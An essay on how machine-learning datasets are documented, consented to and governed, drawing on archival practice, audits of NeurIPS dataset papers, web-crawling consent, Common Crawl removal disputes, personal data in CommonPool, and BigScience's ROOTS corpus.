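NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 and required authors to submit documentation, so it should be a good place to find well-described datasets. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, drew up a rubric for scoring them. They based it on data curation, the practice of managing data over its whole life, which has roots in libraries and archives. Unlike the creators of datasheets, they borrowed from this practice deliberately, and they cite Jo and Gebru.

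They first tried the rubric on 25 datasets and found it hard to apply. The criteria left much room for interpretation, reviewers needed some knowledge of data curation, and it was unclear how much documentation a dataset's creators should be responsible for. Some words also had different meanings in the two fields. For example, a paper passes the rubric's "reliability" criterion if it describes the phenomena that the data represent, but a machine-learning researcher might take the word to mean consistent measurement.

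For the full audit, *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024), Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues refined the criteria for 13 of the rubric's 18 elements and tested the revised rubric on five more datasets. They then applied it to 30 others, chosen at random, ten each from 2021, 2022 and 2023. This brings the total to 60 datasets, but the results below come only from the last 30.

| Category | Elements | Results in the final round |
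|---|---|---|
| Scope | Context, purpose and motivation; requirements | All passed on context, purpose and motivation |
| Ethics and reflection | Ethicality; domain knowledge and data practices; context awareness; environmental footprint | None passed on context awareness or environmental footprint |
| Data pipeline | Collection; processing; annotation | 93% passed on each |
| Data quality | Suitability; representativeness; authenticity; reliability; structured documentation | All passed on suitability and reliability |
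| Data management | Findability; accessibility; interoperability; reusability | Findability and reusability among the areas most in need of work |

For each element, a reviewer first decides whether the documentation meets a minimum standard and, if it does, scores it as full, partial or none against a standard of excellence. One paper described the videos its authors had taken screen recordings from, so it met the minimum for reliability. It fell short of excellence because nobody else could access the videos to check.

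In the final round, two of the four reviewers assessed each dataset. Their agreement was high, with a median of 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But they could change their scores after reading and discussing each other's, so two people working separately might agree less.

The best-documented dataset met the minimum standard on 86% of the elements, and the worst-documented met it on 39%. On the standard of excellence, the best dataset had full scores on half of the elements, and two datasets had no full scores. Fourteen of the 18 elements had a pass rate above 50% at the minimum standard, but only one received full scores more than 50% of the time.

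The two elements that every dataset failed had strict criteria. Context awareness required a positionality statement, in which researchers consider how their own background may have affected their work, and environmental footprint required a figure for the footprint of creating the dataset. Neither was customary at NeurIPS. Without these two elements, the highest possible score was 16 out of 18, or 89%. The best dataset averaged 15.5, so it met nearly all the other criteria. Readers who think positionality statements are unnecessary can add some points to every dataset's score, but the wide gap between the best and the worst remains.

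### Changes from year to year

The median share of elements that met the minimum standard fell from 78% in 2021 to 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023, an overall drop from 14 rubric elements to 11. The median share with full scores for excellence fell from 29% to 25% and then 13%. NeurIPS had meanwhile added requirements, including metadata, widely used file formats and plans for long-term preservation.

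The sample included only ten datasets for each year, out of hundreds of accepted papers, so a different ten could easily have given different medians. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of improvement, which is as much as the sample can support.

They also report that the use of structured documentation, such as datasheets, fell from 80% to 50%. This is hard to reconcile with the study by Giner-Miguelez and colleagues, which found a documentation attachment with 211 of 232 dataset papers (91%) from the same track and years. If 91% of the 2023 papers had such an attachment, the chance of finding five or fewer in a random sample of ten would be about one in 1,000. The two teams probably counted different things. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues might have counted an attachment with a few paragraphs about hosting and licences, which the other team would not have counted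 as structured documentation.

NeurIPS has since moved towards documentation that software can check. From 2025 it required new datasets to include metadata in Croissant, a format promoted by the industry consortium MLCommons. Croissant is closer to EAD than to a datasheet because it gives each piece of information a fixed place. A program can therefore detect an empty field, but it cannot determine whether a dataset's creators thought about their answers.

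### Data journals and NeurIPS

Scientists in other fields often describe their datasets in specialized data journals. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues compared 4,041 papers from two of these journals, *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, with the 232 from NeurIPS. They used a language model to look for each kind of information and counted it as present even if the paper gave little detail.

| Information present | Data journals | NeurIPS |
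|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalize | 8% | 65% |
| Social concerns, such as bias or privacy* | 12% | 58% |
| Plans for maintenance | 0.4% | 54% |
| Context of speech, for language datasets | 17–18% | 72% |
| Profile of the people in the data* | 64% | 38% |
| Profile of the people who collected the data | 4% | 3% |
| Profile of the people who annotated the data† | 4% | 2% |

*For datasets about people. †For datasets with annotations.

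NeurIPS authors did much better than journal authors on limits, social concerns and maintenance, all of which appear in the documentation frameworks that the conference recommended. Journal authors did well on the points that their own journals' instructions mentioned, such as how the data was collected, which more than 97% of them described. Authors seem to answer many of the questions that publishers ask, which is the best evidence that forms have some effect. It isn't proof, because the two groups work in different fields and have different reasons to publish data.

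The journals' advantage in describing the people in the data probably comes from medicine, where researchers routinely report the age and sex of their patients. Almost nobody in either group described the people who collected or annotated the data, although the frameworks cover them. An earlier survey of more than 100 papers on computer-vision datasets had similar results. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that 37% of those papers did not describe the annotators at all, and only 8% gave their demographics.

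### When the description is wrong

None of these measurements shows whether the documentation is accurate. Longjohn and colleagues describe a dataset of German bank customers' records that researchers have used since 1994 to predict who will repay a loan. The repository's description mixed up the codes for eight of the variables. In the housing column, for example, 2 meant that a customer rented, but the description listed it as owning a home.

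The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the error much as an archivist would, by going back to old papers about the data. She donated a corrected version in 2019, after many researchers had already used the uncorrected one. A reviewer with a rubric would probably have passed the faulty description, because it was complete and clearly laid out. Longjohn and colleagues want repositories to review documentation before they release a dataset, name a person who will answer questions about it, and collect reports of errors afterwards.

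### Reflection and box-ticking

Pushkarna and colleagues watched more than 18 people create data cards and interviewed ten. Many saved time by starting from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template, but errors spread from one card to the next, and people deleted questions that later turned out to be relevant. They also wrote "N/A" when they did not know the answer, so readers could not tell whether a question was irrelevant or unanswered. Participants in the data-card workshops had considered that distinction important.

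Bhardwaj and colleagues found something similar in the ethics sections of NeurIPS papers. Authors who documented consent tended to write only as much as the conference's checklist required, and fewer than 20% of papers earned even a partial score for excellence on ethics. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their own rubric could encourage box-ticking, and that documentation is no substitute for talking to the people who made a dataset.

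Filling in a form sometimes leads people to reconsider a dataset. Some teams that worked on data cards noticed problems in their datasets, such as a high proportion of unknown values that needed an explanation, or labels that team members understood differently. Longjohn and colleagues add that researchers have written datasheets for well-known datasets years after release and found warning signs that the original makers could have caught. Even a late datasheet can therefore be useful if its author is curious about the answers.

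The contents of a form also depend on when it is filled in. A datasheet written just before a conference deadline will mostly contain what its author still remembers. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite earlier research which found that teams tend to record their decisions but not their reasons, and that later users cannot recover those reasons. At Hoover, the curator records the evaluation behind an appraisal decision as part of making it. Pushkarna and colleagues likewise recommend that teams fill in a data card while they build the dataset, and assign each question to the person best able to answer it.

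Independent reviewers can also improve documentation. At Google, reviewers who had no part in making a dataset at first gave vague comments on its data card. When Pushkarna and colleagues asked them to rate the card on five scales, give evidence for each rating and suggest improvements, their comments became specific enough for the teams to use. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose that NeurIPS appoint reviewers just for dataset documentation and consider their findings when deciding which papers to accept. Their own reviewers eventually needed about an hour per dataset. At that rate, one person could have reviewed all 232 dataset papers from the first three years of the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track in about six working weeks.

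## Consent and community control over records

A good datasheet lets readers learn whose words or pictures a dataset contains. Those people usually had no say in the collection, and many do not know about it. Jo and Gebru look to community archives for a remedy, because there the group that appears in the records also controls them.

### Community archives and Mukurtu

Many community archives began because established institutions had ignored a group's history. Jo and Gebru mention the British Feminist Archive, which began collecting diaries, letters and photographs in 1978, and the Black Cultural Archive, which dates from 1981. More than a million people in the UK have reportedly taken part in such projects. Outside funders sometimes help, for example by sending rural areas kits for digitizing old audio and video recordings. Jo and Gebru had seen no similar effort to widen the range of machine-learning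 data.

Some groups also want to keep part of their records from outsiders. Mukurtu is free software that its developers built with Indigenous communities for this purpose. Mukurtu's *Understanding Communities and Cultural Protocols* explains that each site first defines its communities, such as a tribal nation, a family or a museum. Each community then sets up cultural protocols, which are rules about who may see an item. A protocol can follow the community's customs about seasons, gender or ceremonies. Anyone can view an item under an open protocol, but a strict protocol limits viewing to logged-in members. Every item needs at least one protocol, so whoever uploads a photograph must first decide who may see it.

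An item can also have several protocols. The California Indian Museum and Cultural Center's *Mukurtu Community Guide* (2018) gives the example of an item under both "Women Only" and "Elders Only". If 40 people belong to the first protocol, 15 to the second and nine to both, only those nine can see the item. Stewards manage each protocol's membership and can edit everything under it, while ordinary contributors can change only their own items.

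Communities control the descriptions too. According to UCLA's *Mukurtu*, they can add their own accounts of an item and traditional knowledge about it alongside the standard catalogue fields. They can also attach Traditional Knowledge Labels to material that is in the public domain or owned by an outside institution. Mukurtu's *Our Mission* describes these labels as adding information about access, use, circulation and attribution. The labels give a community much less control than a strict protocol, which prevents a crawler without a login from fetching an item. If a labelled page is open to the public, a crawler can copy it without the label.

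### Who chooses the labels

Machine-learning researchers often use crowdsourcing, recruiting many people, usually online, to label data. Jo and Gebru object that the researchers nearly always supply a fixed list of labels. Someone sorting photographs may have to mark each person as male or female, though the person pictured might choose neither. A longer list would not satisfy everyone. Jo and Gebru cite research in which non-binary and gender-nonconforming people overwhelmingly objected to automatic gender recognition itself.

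Official categories also change. The 1860 US census had three racial categories: white, black and "mulatto". By 1890 there were eight, including "quadroon", "octoroon", Chinese and Japanese. Jo and Gebru write that people could choose among these options, but census takers filled in the forms in those years. This makes their example stronger, because the people counted controlled neither the categories nor the answers.

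One of the few exceptions found in machine learning was Google's Project Respect, which asked the public to write positive statements about LGBTQ+ people in their own words, to offset negative language online. Open answers are harder to analyse, however. If 50 people describe their gender in 30 ways, a researcher who wants to compare a model's error rates between groups will have to combine some of the answers into categories the researcher chooses.

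Self-description isn't always what a researcher needs. Jo and Gebru point out that a study of discrimination may have to record how other people perceive someone. A dataset could hold both descriptions and restrict access to each separately. Participants could set those restrictions themselves, as Jo and Gebru propose and Mukurtu already allows.

### Permission on the web

Web crawlers collect pages without asking the people who wrote them. Since the 1990s, site owners have used robots.txt files to ask particular crawlers not to fetch certain pages, partly to stop search engines from overloading their servers. All the major search engines comply, but robots.txt is not legally enforceable. A site's terms of service can set more detailed conditions, such as no commercial use, and may support a lawsuit. Most crawlers ignore these terms because they are written for people.

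Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), argue that the tools website owners use to control crawling, such as robots.txt, are poorly suited to AI training. Owners can use robots.txt to set rules for particular crawlers but not for particular uses of their data, and they must know each crawler's name in advance. Someone who wants to appear in search results but not in training data depends on companies running a separate crawler for each. Common Crawl cannot offer that kind of choice, because linguists and AI companies download the same files collected by its crawler, CCBot.

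A new rule in robots.txt affects only later visits, and the text in C4 dates from April 2019, when few site owners had any reason to think about language models. Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether the absence of a restriction ever amounted to consent. The site owner also decides for everyone who posts there. A forum's owner can let crawlers collect a member's account of an illness, or block them from collecting the work of a poet who wants as many readers as possible, including machines.

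### An audit of 14,000 websites

Longpre and colleagues examined the websites behind the large datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most tokens to each dataset, about 3,950 sites once duplicates were removed, and added 10,000 chosen at random from the sites that appeared in all three. They used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to retrieve monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

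A site's tokens counted as restricted if its robots.txt file completely barred at least one of the crawlers run by five AI developers and some non-profit archives. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three datasets were restricted. By April 2024, 5–7% were. Among the largest sources, the share rose from less than 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites changed most, with nearly 45% of the tokens from the large ones restricted, up from 3% a year earlier.

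These figures overstate the restrictions on most individual developers. Among C4's largest sources, sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, while those that barred Meta held 4.1%. Longpre and colleagues think many site owners had not heard of the smaller developers' crawlers or could not keep their lists of blocked crawlers up to date. Some owners tried to bar Anthropic but named crawlers the company says it does not use.

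The terms of service were stricter and often disagreed with robots.txt. The table combines the published categories for C4's largest sources.

| Restrictions in robots.txt | Terms forbid crawling | Terms do not forbid crawling |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 11.3% of tokens | 9.6% |
| Partial | 13.3% | 22.8% |
| None | 35.1% | 8.0% |

Nearly 60% of the tokens came from sites whose terms forbade crawling, but more than half of those tokens had no matching restriction in robots.txt. A developer whose crawler obeyed robots.txt would still have collected a lot of text against the owners' written terms. Conversely, a site whose terms forbid only commercial use may block every crawler in robots.txt, and so keep out academics it did not mean to exclude.

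More recent figures suggest that blocking is now common, at least on the sites monitored by IPTC, the news-industry standards body. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* found that 41.3% of these sites blocked CCBot and 38.5% blocked ByteDance's crawler. These are shares of sites, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier shares of tokens. IPTC's 2026 guidance recommends thirteen techniques for opting out of data mining, which suggests that the web is still far from having a single way to refuse.

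Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, reports that some publishers have also added contracts that allow crawling only for search. They plan to invoice AI companies that ignore the condition and sue those that do not pay.

Longpre and colleagues would prefer a standard that lets owners permit or refuse particular uses, such as search, non-commercial AI, or AI that credits its sources. Tori Noble, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, warns that some companies are trying to write their business models into new internet standards. Noble argues that journalists, watchdogs and archives also depend on automated access to public pages.

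Archives have already lost some of that access. Nieman Lab counted more than 340 local US news sites that limit the Internet Archive, according to Techdirt. Major publishers had begun to block it because they feared AI companies would take their articles from its copies. If this continues, historians will lose part of the record of local news, and researchers will find it harder to repeat the 2024 audit, which relied on the same archive.

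### Removing pages from Common Crawl

A publisher that blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, today may still have years of articles in Common Crawl's older files, so several publishers asked Common Crawl to delete them. It agreed to requests from the *New York Times* and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish publishers. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that articles from the *Times* and the Danish publishers were still available, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026).

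In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, denied lying to publishers. He said that the organization cannot edit its published archive files "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides the pages from its public search tools. He added that a search with no results does not confirm removal, because the tools were not designed for that.

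Common Crawl may have removed material more fully in at least one case. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reports, citing a press release by the Dutch anti-piracy foundation BREIN, that Common Crawl removed two million news articles. BREIN published the release on the same day as Skrenta's reply. Either Common Crawl can delete pages from old files after all, or BREIN used "removes" for what Skrenta describes as filtering and hiding.

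Common Crawl started a public registry of legal opt-out requests in September 2025, and one entry, from the News/Media Alliance, covers more than 900 news websites. But the Alliance complained in its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) that the registry applied only to future crawling, and that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years for Common Crawl to remove older pages. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) names CNN, NBC and USA Today among 20 publishers in the pushback.

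In June 2026, Digital Content Next, another publishers' association, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and delete what it had. The association's lawyers wrote that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", meaning that the collector should ask first. They also said that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying, then said much later that the technical costs had prevented it from doing so.

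An archive that withdraws a box from its reading room can enforce the decision because it still has the only copy. Common Crawl gives its files away, so hiding a page from a search tool does little to stop someone who downloads the files directly, and deleting the page would not remove it from copies that developers already have. Permission would therefore have to come before collection to be fully effective.

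### Personal records in CommonPool

Private individuals may not know that their records are in a dataset, and unlike publishers, they have no trade associations to write letters for them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports a search for such records in CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. In April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million pairs. They used software to read text inside the images and flag possible personal information, then checked the flagged examples by hand because the software made many mistakes.

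The training images included credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and children's birth certificates. One photograph showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Such pictures often came from news articles or blogs, so a parent may have agreed to publication there, but not necessarily to the picture's use in training an image generator.

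The researchers measured résumés most carefully. A keyword search found 3,770 possible examples, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After discarding illegible and obviously fake documents, they had 805. They matched 168 of these to a person online, usually on LinkedIn, by at least three shared details. Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, this implies about 168,000 such résumés in all, with a likely range of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search was mostly in English and missed people without public profiles.

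Some of the résumés disclosed a disability, a religion or a criminal record. Others included details of third parties, such as referees' phone numbers and children's dates of birth. About 80% of the 168 résumés came from three image or document hosting sites, so it was often unclear who had uploaded them.

CommonPool's makers took some precautions, including software that blurs faces by default. The audit estimates that the software missed at least 100 million images of faces. The blurring also depends on a list of each face's position, which anyone can use to find the faces. People can search for their own data and ask for its removal, but they first have to suspect it is there.

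CommonPool distributes web addresses instead of images, so each user has to download the pictures again. A deleted photograph will not download, which should help people who have changed their minds, but its caption remains in the dataset and a copy may survive on another site. By April 2025, 21.4% of the addresses in the sample failed, and in about a fifth of those cases the server refused permission. CommonPool's downloading program respects restrictions attached to a single image but ignores a site's robots.txt file, so an owner who has barred crawlers from the whole site would still have to mark every picture.

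### Four responsibilities

Permission from the rights holder would not solve all these problems. A job seeker who owns the copyright in a résumé cannot really consent for the referees named in it. In 2016, Caswell and Cifor described four responsibilities of archivists, based on feminist ethics and what they call radical empathy, that cover more of the people affected. The last column of the table applies each responsibility to a résumé in CommonPool.

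| Responsibility to | What the archivist should consider | The résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Whether and how the creator would want others to see the record | The job seeker wanted employers to read it |
| Subjects | What people described in the record, often without their knowledge, would choose | Referees and children did not choose to appear |
| Users | How finding a record, or failing to find one, may affect someone | A person searching the dataset may find their own home address |
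| Community | Lasting effects on people who never use the record | A hiring program trained on résumés may judge later applicants |

The approach is useful when nobody can obtain consent, because it still requires the archivist to consider what absent people would want. But the archivist may guess wrongly, and the four groups may want different things. A survivor of abuse might want a record open as evidence, while another person named in it wants it closed. The responsibilities Caswell and Cifor describe give the archivist reasons to weigh but no formula for choosing between them.

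Nobody could do this separately for 12.8 billion images, but developers could do it for kinds of documents, for example by excluding all résumés because they name other people. Most matches from the audit's keyword search were not genuine, legible résumés, but removing every match would have excluded only 0.03% of the sample. That is a small loss for the protection it would give referees and children, although the search would still miss many résumés.

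### A licence for isiXhosa speech

People have more control over their data if collectors ask for their consent at the start. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of native speakers reading aloud in isiXhosa, a South African language. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues released it under a licence designed to protect the interests of people who create such data and to give local communities a fair share of the benefits.

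Contributors to Danish Dynaword have little say over what others do with the text, because its licences must be open. The isiXhosa project, by contrast, treats control over reuse as part of the agreement. But its speakers knew they were recording for a dataset, so the project offers little guidance on the billions of web pages that developers already have.

A licence is also weaker than a Mukurtu login, since it works only if people read it and comply. The Data Provenance Initiative found that websites that share datasets often list the wrong licence. Communities that license their recordings may need someone to watch for such errors, and money for a lawyer when they find a mistake.

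### Quality, burden and the choice to stay out

Some critics fear that more contributors will lower quality. Jo and Gebru reply that some projects need expert help. Someone collecting regional dialects, for instance, might work with anthropologists who know which groups to approach. Mukurtu's documentation suggests a more specific answer. A community can place new uploads under a review protocol, which hides them until a committee has checked them. The collection can then grow only as fast as the committee can review uploads, but adding contributors need not lower its quality. Community members may also correct mistakes that an outside expert would miss, such as the wrong name for a dance.

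The extra work that Desai and colleagues warned about is a more serious problem, since a small community may have only a few elders who can judge whether a recording is suitable for outsiders. Developers can pay for this work. Longpre and colleagues paid the people who labelled websites for their audit $25–30 an hour, and there is no obvious reason to pay elders less for their knowledge of a ceremony. But even with payment, only those few elders can do the work, so some communities will reasonably decline.

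Opting out also takes work. A person worried that CommonPool includes their images has to search billions of them, and a site owner has to keep track of new crawlers. This work is unpaid, and it often comes after others have already copied the material. Community control requires more work from a group at the start, but it can spare members a search that most of them wouldn't know to make.

Some people will want to stay out of datasets altogether. The outreach that Jo and Gebru recommend could become pressure if collectors forget Hegarty's point that an absence can be a choice. A dataset that respects such choices may be less representative. Longpre and colleagues expect crawls that obey robots.txt to contain less text from news sites and forums and more from shops and organizations.

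Collectors can distinguish people who refused from people nobody asked. If the documentation records that a community declined to take part, later developers will know not to fill the gap by scraping its members' public posts. The note itself needs the community's agreement, because some groups may not want outsiders to know that the records exist. Mukurtu allows for this by hiding a strict protocol's page from the public.

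## Shared institutions, professional staff and ethics codes

A record that a community declined to take part is useful only if people still respect the refusal years later. Archives can honor such refusals over time because they have permanent staff, who often work under a code of ethics, and because many archives share costs with other institutions. Jo and Gebru recommend both arrangements for machine learning, since careful collection takes money and expertise that small organizations lack.

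### How library consortia share costs

In the early twentieth century, libraries and archives began to form consortia, groups that pool money, services and holdings. By September 2003, an international coalition had more than 170 consortia as members, over 100 of them in the United States. A library can join several consortia. North Carolina State University, for example, belongs to nine.

Members of a library consortium pay less when they buy journal subscriptions and computer systems together. They also tell each other what they hold, so two libraries need not both collect the same local newspaper. A small library with a few rare items can reach more readers through a well-known consortium than through its own catalogue.

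HathiTrust keeps digitized books from research libraries and has more than 200 member libraries and 19 million volumes (Cohen, 2026, *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books*). Its expert team researches which books are out of copyright. Once the team has settled the status of a 1931 novel, for example, no member library needs to repeat the work. Blind readers at any member library can also request a screen-reader-compatible copy of any title.

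In the 1990s and 2000s, critics complained that consortia had produced bureaucracy, unnecessary committees and delay. Members also have unequal budgets, which can give them unequal power. Suppose ten libraries share an annual bill of $1 million. An equal share of $100,000 may be trivial for a large university but ruinous for a small college. If the university agrees to pay half, the others can afford to join, but their fees will double if it leaves, so they will probably hesitate to outvote it.

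A data consortium would have the same problem if one company supplied most of the money, data or computing.

Full mergers of libraries, archives and museums have had mixed results. Cushing and colleagues describe a study of five merged institutions in Australia and New Zealand. Some staff came to respect each other's skills and communicated better, but where managers had merged institutions to cut jobs or simplify the organization chart, staff were likely to retreat into their own professions.

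### Whether ethics codes work

In its code of ethics, the Society of American Archivists asks archivists to promote access, select material responsibly, preserve a diverse record and keep it for future users. Other codes cover special cases, such as rare books or records about Indigenous people. International councils of archives and museums maintain codes in dozens of languages.

Some professional bodies also enforce their codes. An ethics panel considers each alleged breach, and the member can be expelled. Jo and Gebru attribute this procedure to the codes of the UK and Irish archivists' association and an institute for certified records managers. They describe the values in the Society of American Archivists' code but no procedure for enforcing it.

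They think full-time data collectors would be easier to hold to a code than researchers who collect data on the side. Selecting and evaluating data would be a full-time collector's main task, and their professional standing would depend on doing it properly. An organization above the employer could also support a collector whose manager wanted to cut corners.

Jo and Gebru offer no measure of compliance to support this. They do not report how many complaints or expulsions there were, or compare members of professional bodies with other archivists. They also concede that archives may not have found a foolproof way to enforce their codes.

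Expulsion deters a collector only if someone notices a breach and complains, the panel upholds the complaint, and the collector cares about losing membership. If one breach in ten leads to a complaint and panels uphold half of the complaints, a breach has a 5% chance of leading to expulsion. An expelled collector can keep the job if the employer does not require membership. A machine-learning engineer can assemble a dataset of billions of pages without belonging to any professional body.

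Sauer's survey of US manuscript repositories shows that archivists with written rules often give way to people their institution depends on. Fewer than half of the repositories that faced pressure to break a written collecting policy refused, and fear of offending a donor was a common reason for giving way. This is only indirect evidence about ethics codes, because the rules in question were collecting policies, and accepting an unsuitable box of letters may harm nobody.

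A full-time data collector at a company could find it harder to refuse an order than a professor who builds a dataset part-time, because the collector depends on the company and has more to lose. Jo and Gebru's argument therefore holds only if employers value professional membership enough that an expelled collector would struggle to find other work. The argument is plausible under that condition, but nobody has shown that machine learning could meet it.

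A code can be useful even if no one is expelled for breaking it, because a collector can point to a rule instead of relying on personal scruples. Most of the repositories in Sauer's study had cited their written policies to decline a collection. But a code for individuals has little effect if a company's executives choose the sources. Jo and Gebru recognize this, and write that company AI principles will work only if someone can hold the institutions accountable.

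### Data trusts and older language consortia

In 2020, Jo and Gebru pointed to data trusts as a possible counterpart to library consortia. In a data trust, an independent body looks after data on behalf of others and decides who may use it. At the time, the Open Data Institute in the UK was developing the idea but had not yet settled what its trusts would do.

The Open Data Institute has since worked on other ways to share data, and its recent reports cover a National Data Library for UK science, standard licence terms and the government's role as a supplier of data for AI. Some of these could do part of a trust's job. Standard terms, for example, would save a small charity from paying a lawyer to write its own, but would not give it an independent body to check that users comply.

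Language researchers already had consortia of their own, including the Linguistic Data Consortium and Europe's CLARIN. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues explain in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022) that these consortia give members access to many datasets in stable versions. Two teams that download the same dataset years apart can therefore compare their results fairly.

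Membership costs money, however, and new data can take time to arrive. The people in the data usually cannot see how the consortium makes decisions or challenge those decisions. Stable versions also conflict with removal, because a dataset that never changes still contains the text that someone asked to withdraw. Jernite and colleagues designed an organization for BigScience to handle both stable versions and removal requests.

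### BigScience and the ROOTS corpus

BigScience, the collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, began in May 2021 as a one-year project. It grew out of an effort by the company Hugging Face and French language researchers, who had won time on a public supercomputer. For the training data, participants built ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project involved more than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries and over 250 institutions. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered and that hundreds contributed directly to the project's releases. The two papers probably counted participation differently. By either count, the group was far larger than the committee that governs a typical archive's collecting, and it included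 linguists, lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists.

Participants started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers to help. On the advice of language communities, they widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three fluent speakers could add another language if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing. This rule made expertise a requirement for collecting data, which is close to what Jo and Gebru had asked for.

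BigScience held hackathons to find sources, working with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. Participants added each source and a description of it to a shared catalogue. The catalogue reached 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language or language group.

Participants also suggested websites to widen the geographical range. Together with homepages from the catalogue, these came to 614 sites. BigScience looked for their pages in Common Crawl's files instead of crawling the sites itself, and found usable text for 539. Only 147 remained after further checks, one of which removed any site with less than 2 megabytes of text, or roughly 330,000 words of English. A village newspaper could fail the size check even if a local speaker had recommended it, whereas an archivist might value it more for being small and rare.

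Fluent speakers also set the thresholds for filtering web text in their own languages. They defined good text as "written by humans for humans", without judging its grammar or subject. The filters removed 5% of Basque documents and 49% of Bengali ones. A software bug, rather than a committee decision, limited the program code in ROOTS to files under one family of licences.

These efforts added many languages but did not balance the amount of text in each:

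| Part of ROOTS | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|
| English | 30% |
| Simplified Chinese | 16% |
| French | 13% |
| Spanish | 11% |
| 22 African languages together | Less than 0.03% |

More than half of the African text in ROOTS was in Swahili. Only about 170 kilobytes was in Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, which would fit in a short book. Speakers can choose only from text that is already digital, so the catalogue could not replace the recording projects that Jo and Gebru suggested.

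Sources the community chose supplied 62% of ROOTS. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a filtered version of Common Crawl that BigScience included partly for comparison with earlier models. Without OSCAR, the project would also have lacked about a third of the text its computing budget called for. The community's 62% also included web pages, some from suggested sites and some from WuDao, a web corpus that supplied much of the Chinese text. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that it was nearly impossible to identify individual contributors to crawled data and ask for their consent.

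### Who would look after the data

Jernite and colleagues planned to leave the data with many hosts around the world instead of storing it all in one place. A host near the people who supply the data is more likely to know their laws and customs. The table applies their plan to a hypothetical set of interviews from a Wolof-language radio station in Senegal.

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
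| Rights-holders | Decide whether to share their data | The broadcasters and the people they interviewed |
| Provider | Supplies the data and sets conditions | The radio station |
| Host | Stores the data and handles requests for removal | A university library in Dakar |
| Modeler | Trains or studies models under the host's terms | A laboratory in Paris |
| Stewardship organization | Brings the parties together and maintains model licences and tools | An international body with lawyers and advocates |

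Each contract would pass on the conditions in the one before it. If the station allowed only research use, the library would have to include that limit in its agreement with the laboratory. The library could also add its own conditions.

If an interviewee later asked the library to delete a conversation, the library would remove it from its copy. The laboratory could not give its copy to anyone else, and its contract might require it to get a new version, without the interview, after a fixed period. Common Crawl has no such control over its users. Even this plan would not remove the interview from a model the laboratory had already trained.

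The stewardship organization would offer a standard licence to providers who could not afford lawyers and let others write their own, but it would not sign the contracts itself. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia had warned that fully open data could lead to exploitation, so the plan also includes a right to share in the benefits.

BigScience did not manage to establish the full organization before it had to train the model. It carried out parts of the plan instead:

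- It asked some providers for explicit permission, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*.
- It kept sources separate until the last stages of processing, so that staff could trace each document and treat each source differently.
- It released 223 of the 498 component datasets, or 45%, after considering licences, privacy and agreements with the original custodians.
- It let researchers apply for access to the rest, and required users of the released parts to commit to its ethical charter.

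People can also report search results that may violate their privacy or copyright, according to *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023).

BigScience was more successful at choosing sources together than at looking after them. A few hundred people can choose sources at hackathons over several months, but looking after the data requires contracts in many countries and someone to answer removal requests for as long as the data exist. Jernite and colleagues found the legal agreements one of the hardest parts. BigScience was also a one-year project with supercomputer time already booked, so it was poorly suited to building an institution that had to outlast it.

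### Libraries as suppliers of training data

Libraries already have permanent institutions, and several have begun to supply or digitize text for AI. The Library Innovation Lab (2024) at Harvard Law School launched the Institutional Data Initiative to help libraries and government agencies publish their collections as data. Harvard Law School argued that organizations would mine such sources whether or not libraries took part, so libraries should help shape how they did it.

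The initiative's first dataset, *Institutional Books 1.0*, contains 983,004 volumes that Harvard believes to be out of copyright. Anyone can use the catalogue data. To download the text, users must accept a non-commercial licence and give their contact details. At first, the initiative shared the page images only with researchers and libraries that asked to review them, hoping this "minor friction" would help it build working relationships with users.

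Google had scanned the books, and Harvard had to retrieve the files from a Google system. Most files were not ready to download, so the team had to request conversion, and the process took at least 15 days. The team could not retrieve 70,922 of the 1,075,899 listed volumes, though it suspects that at least some of these had never been scanned. *Institutional Books 1.0* acknowledges gifts from Microsoft and OpenAI.

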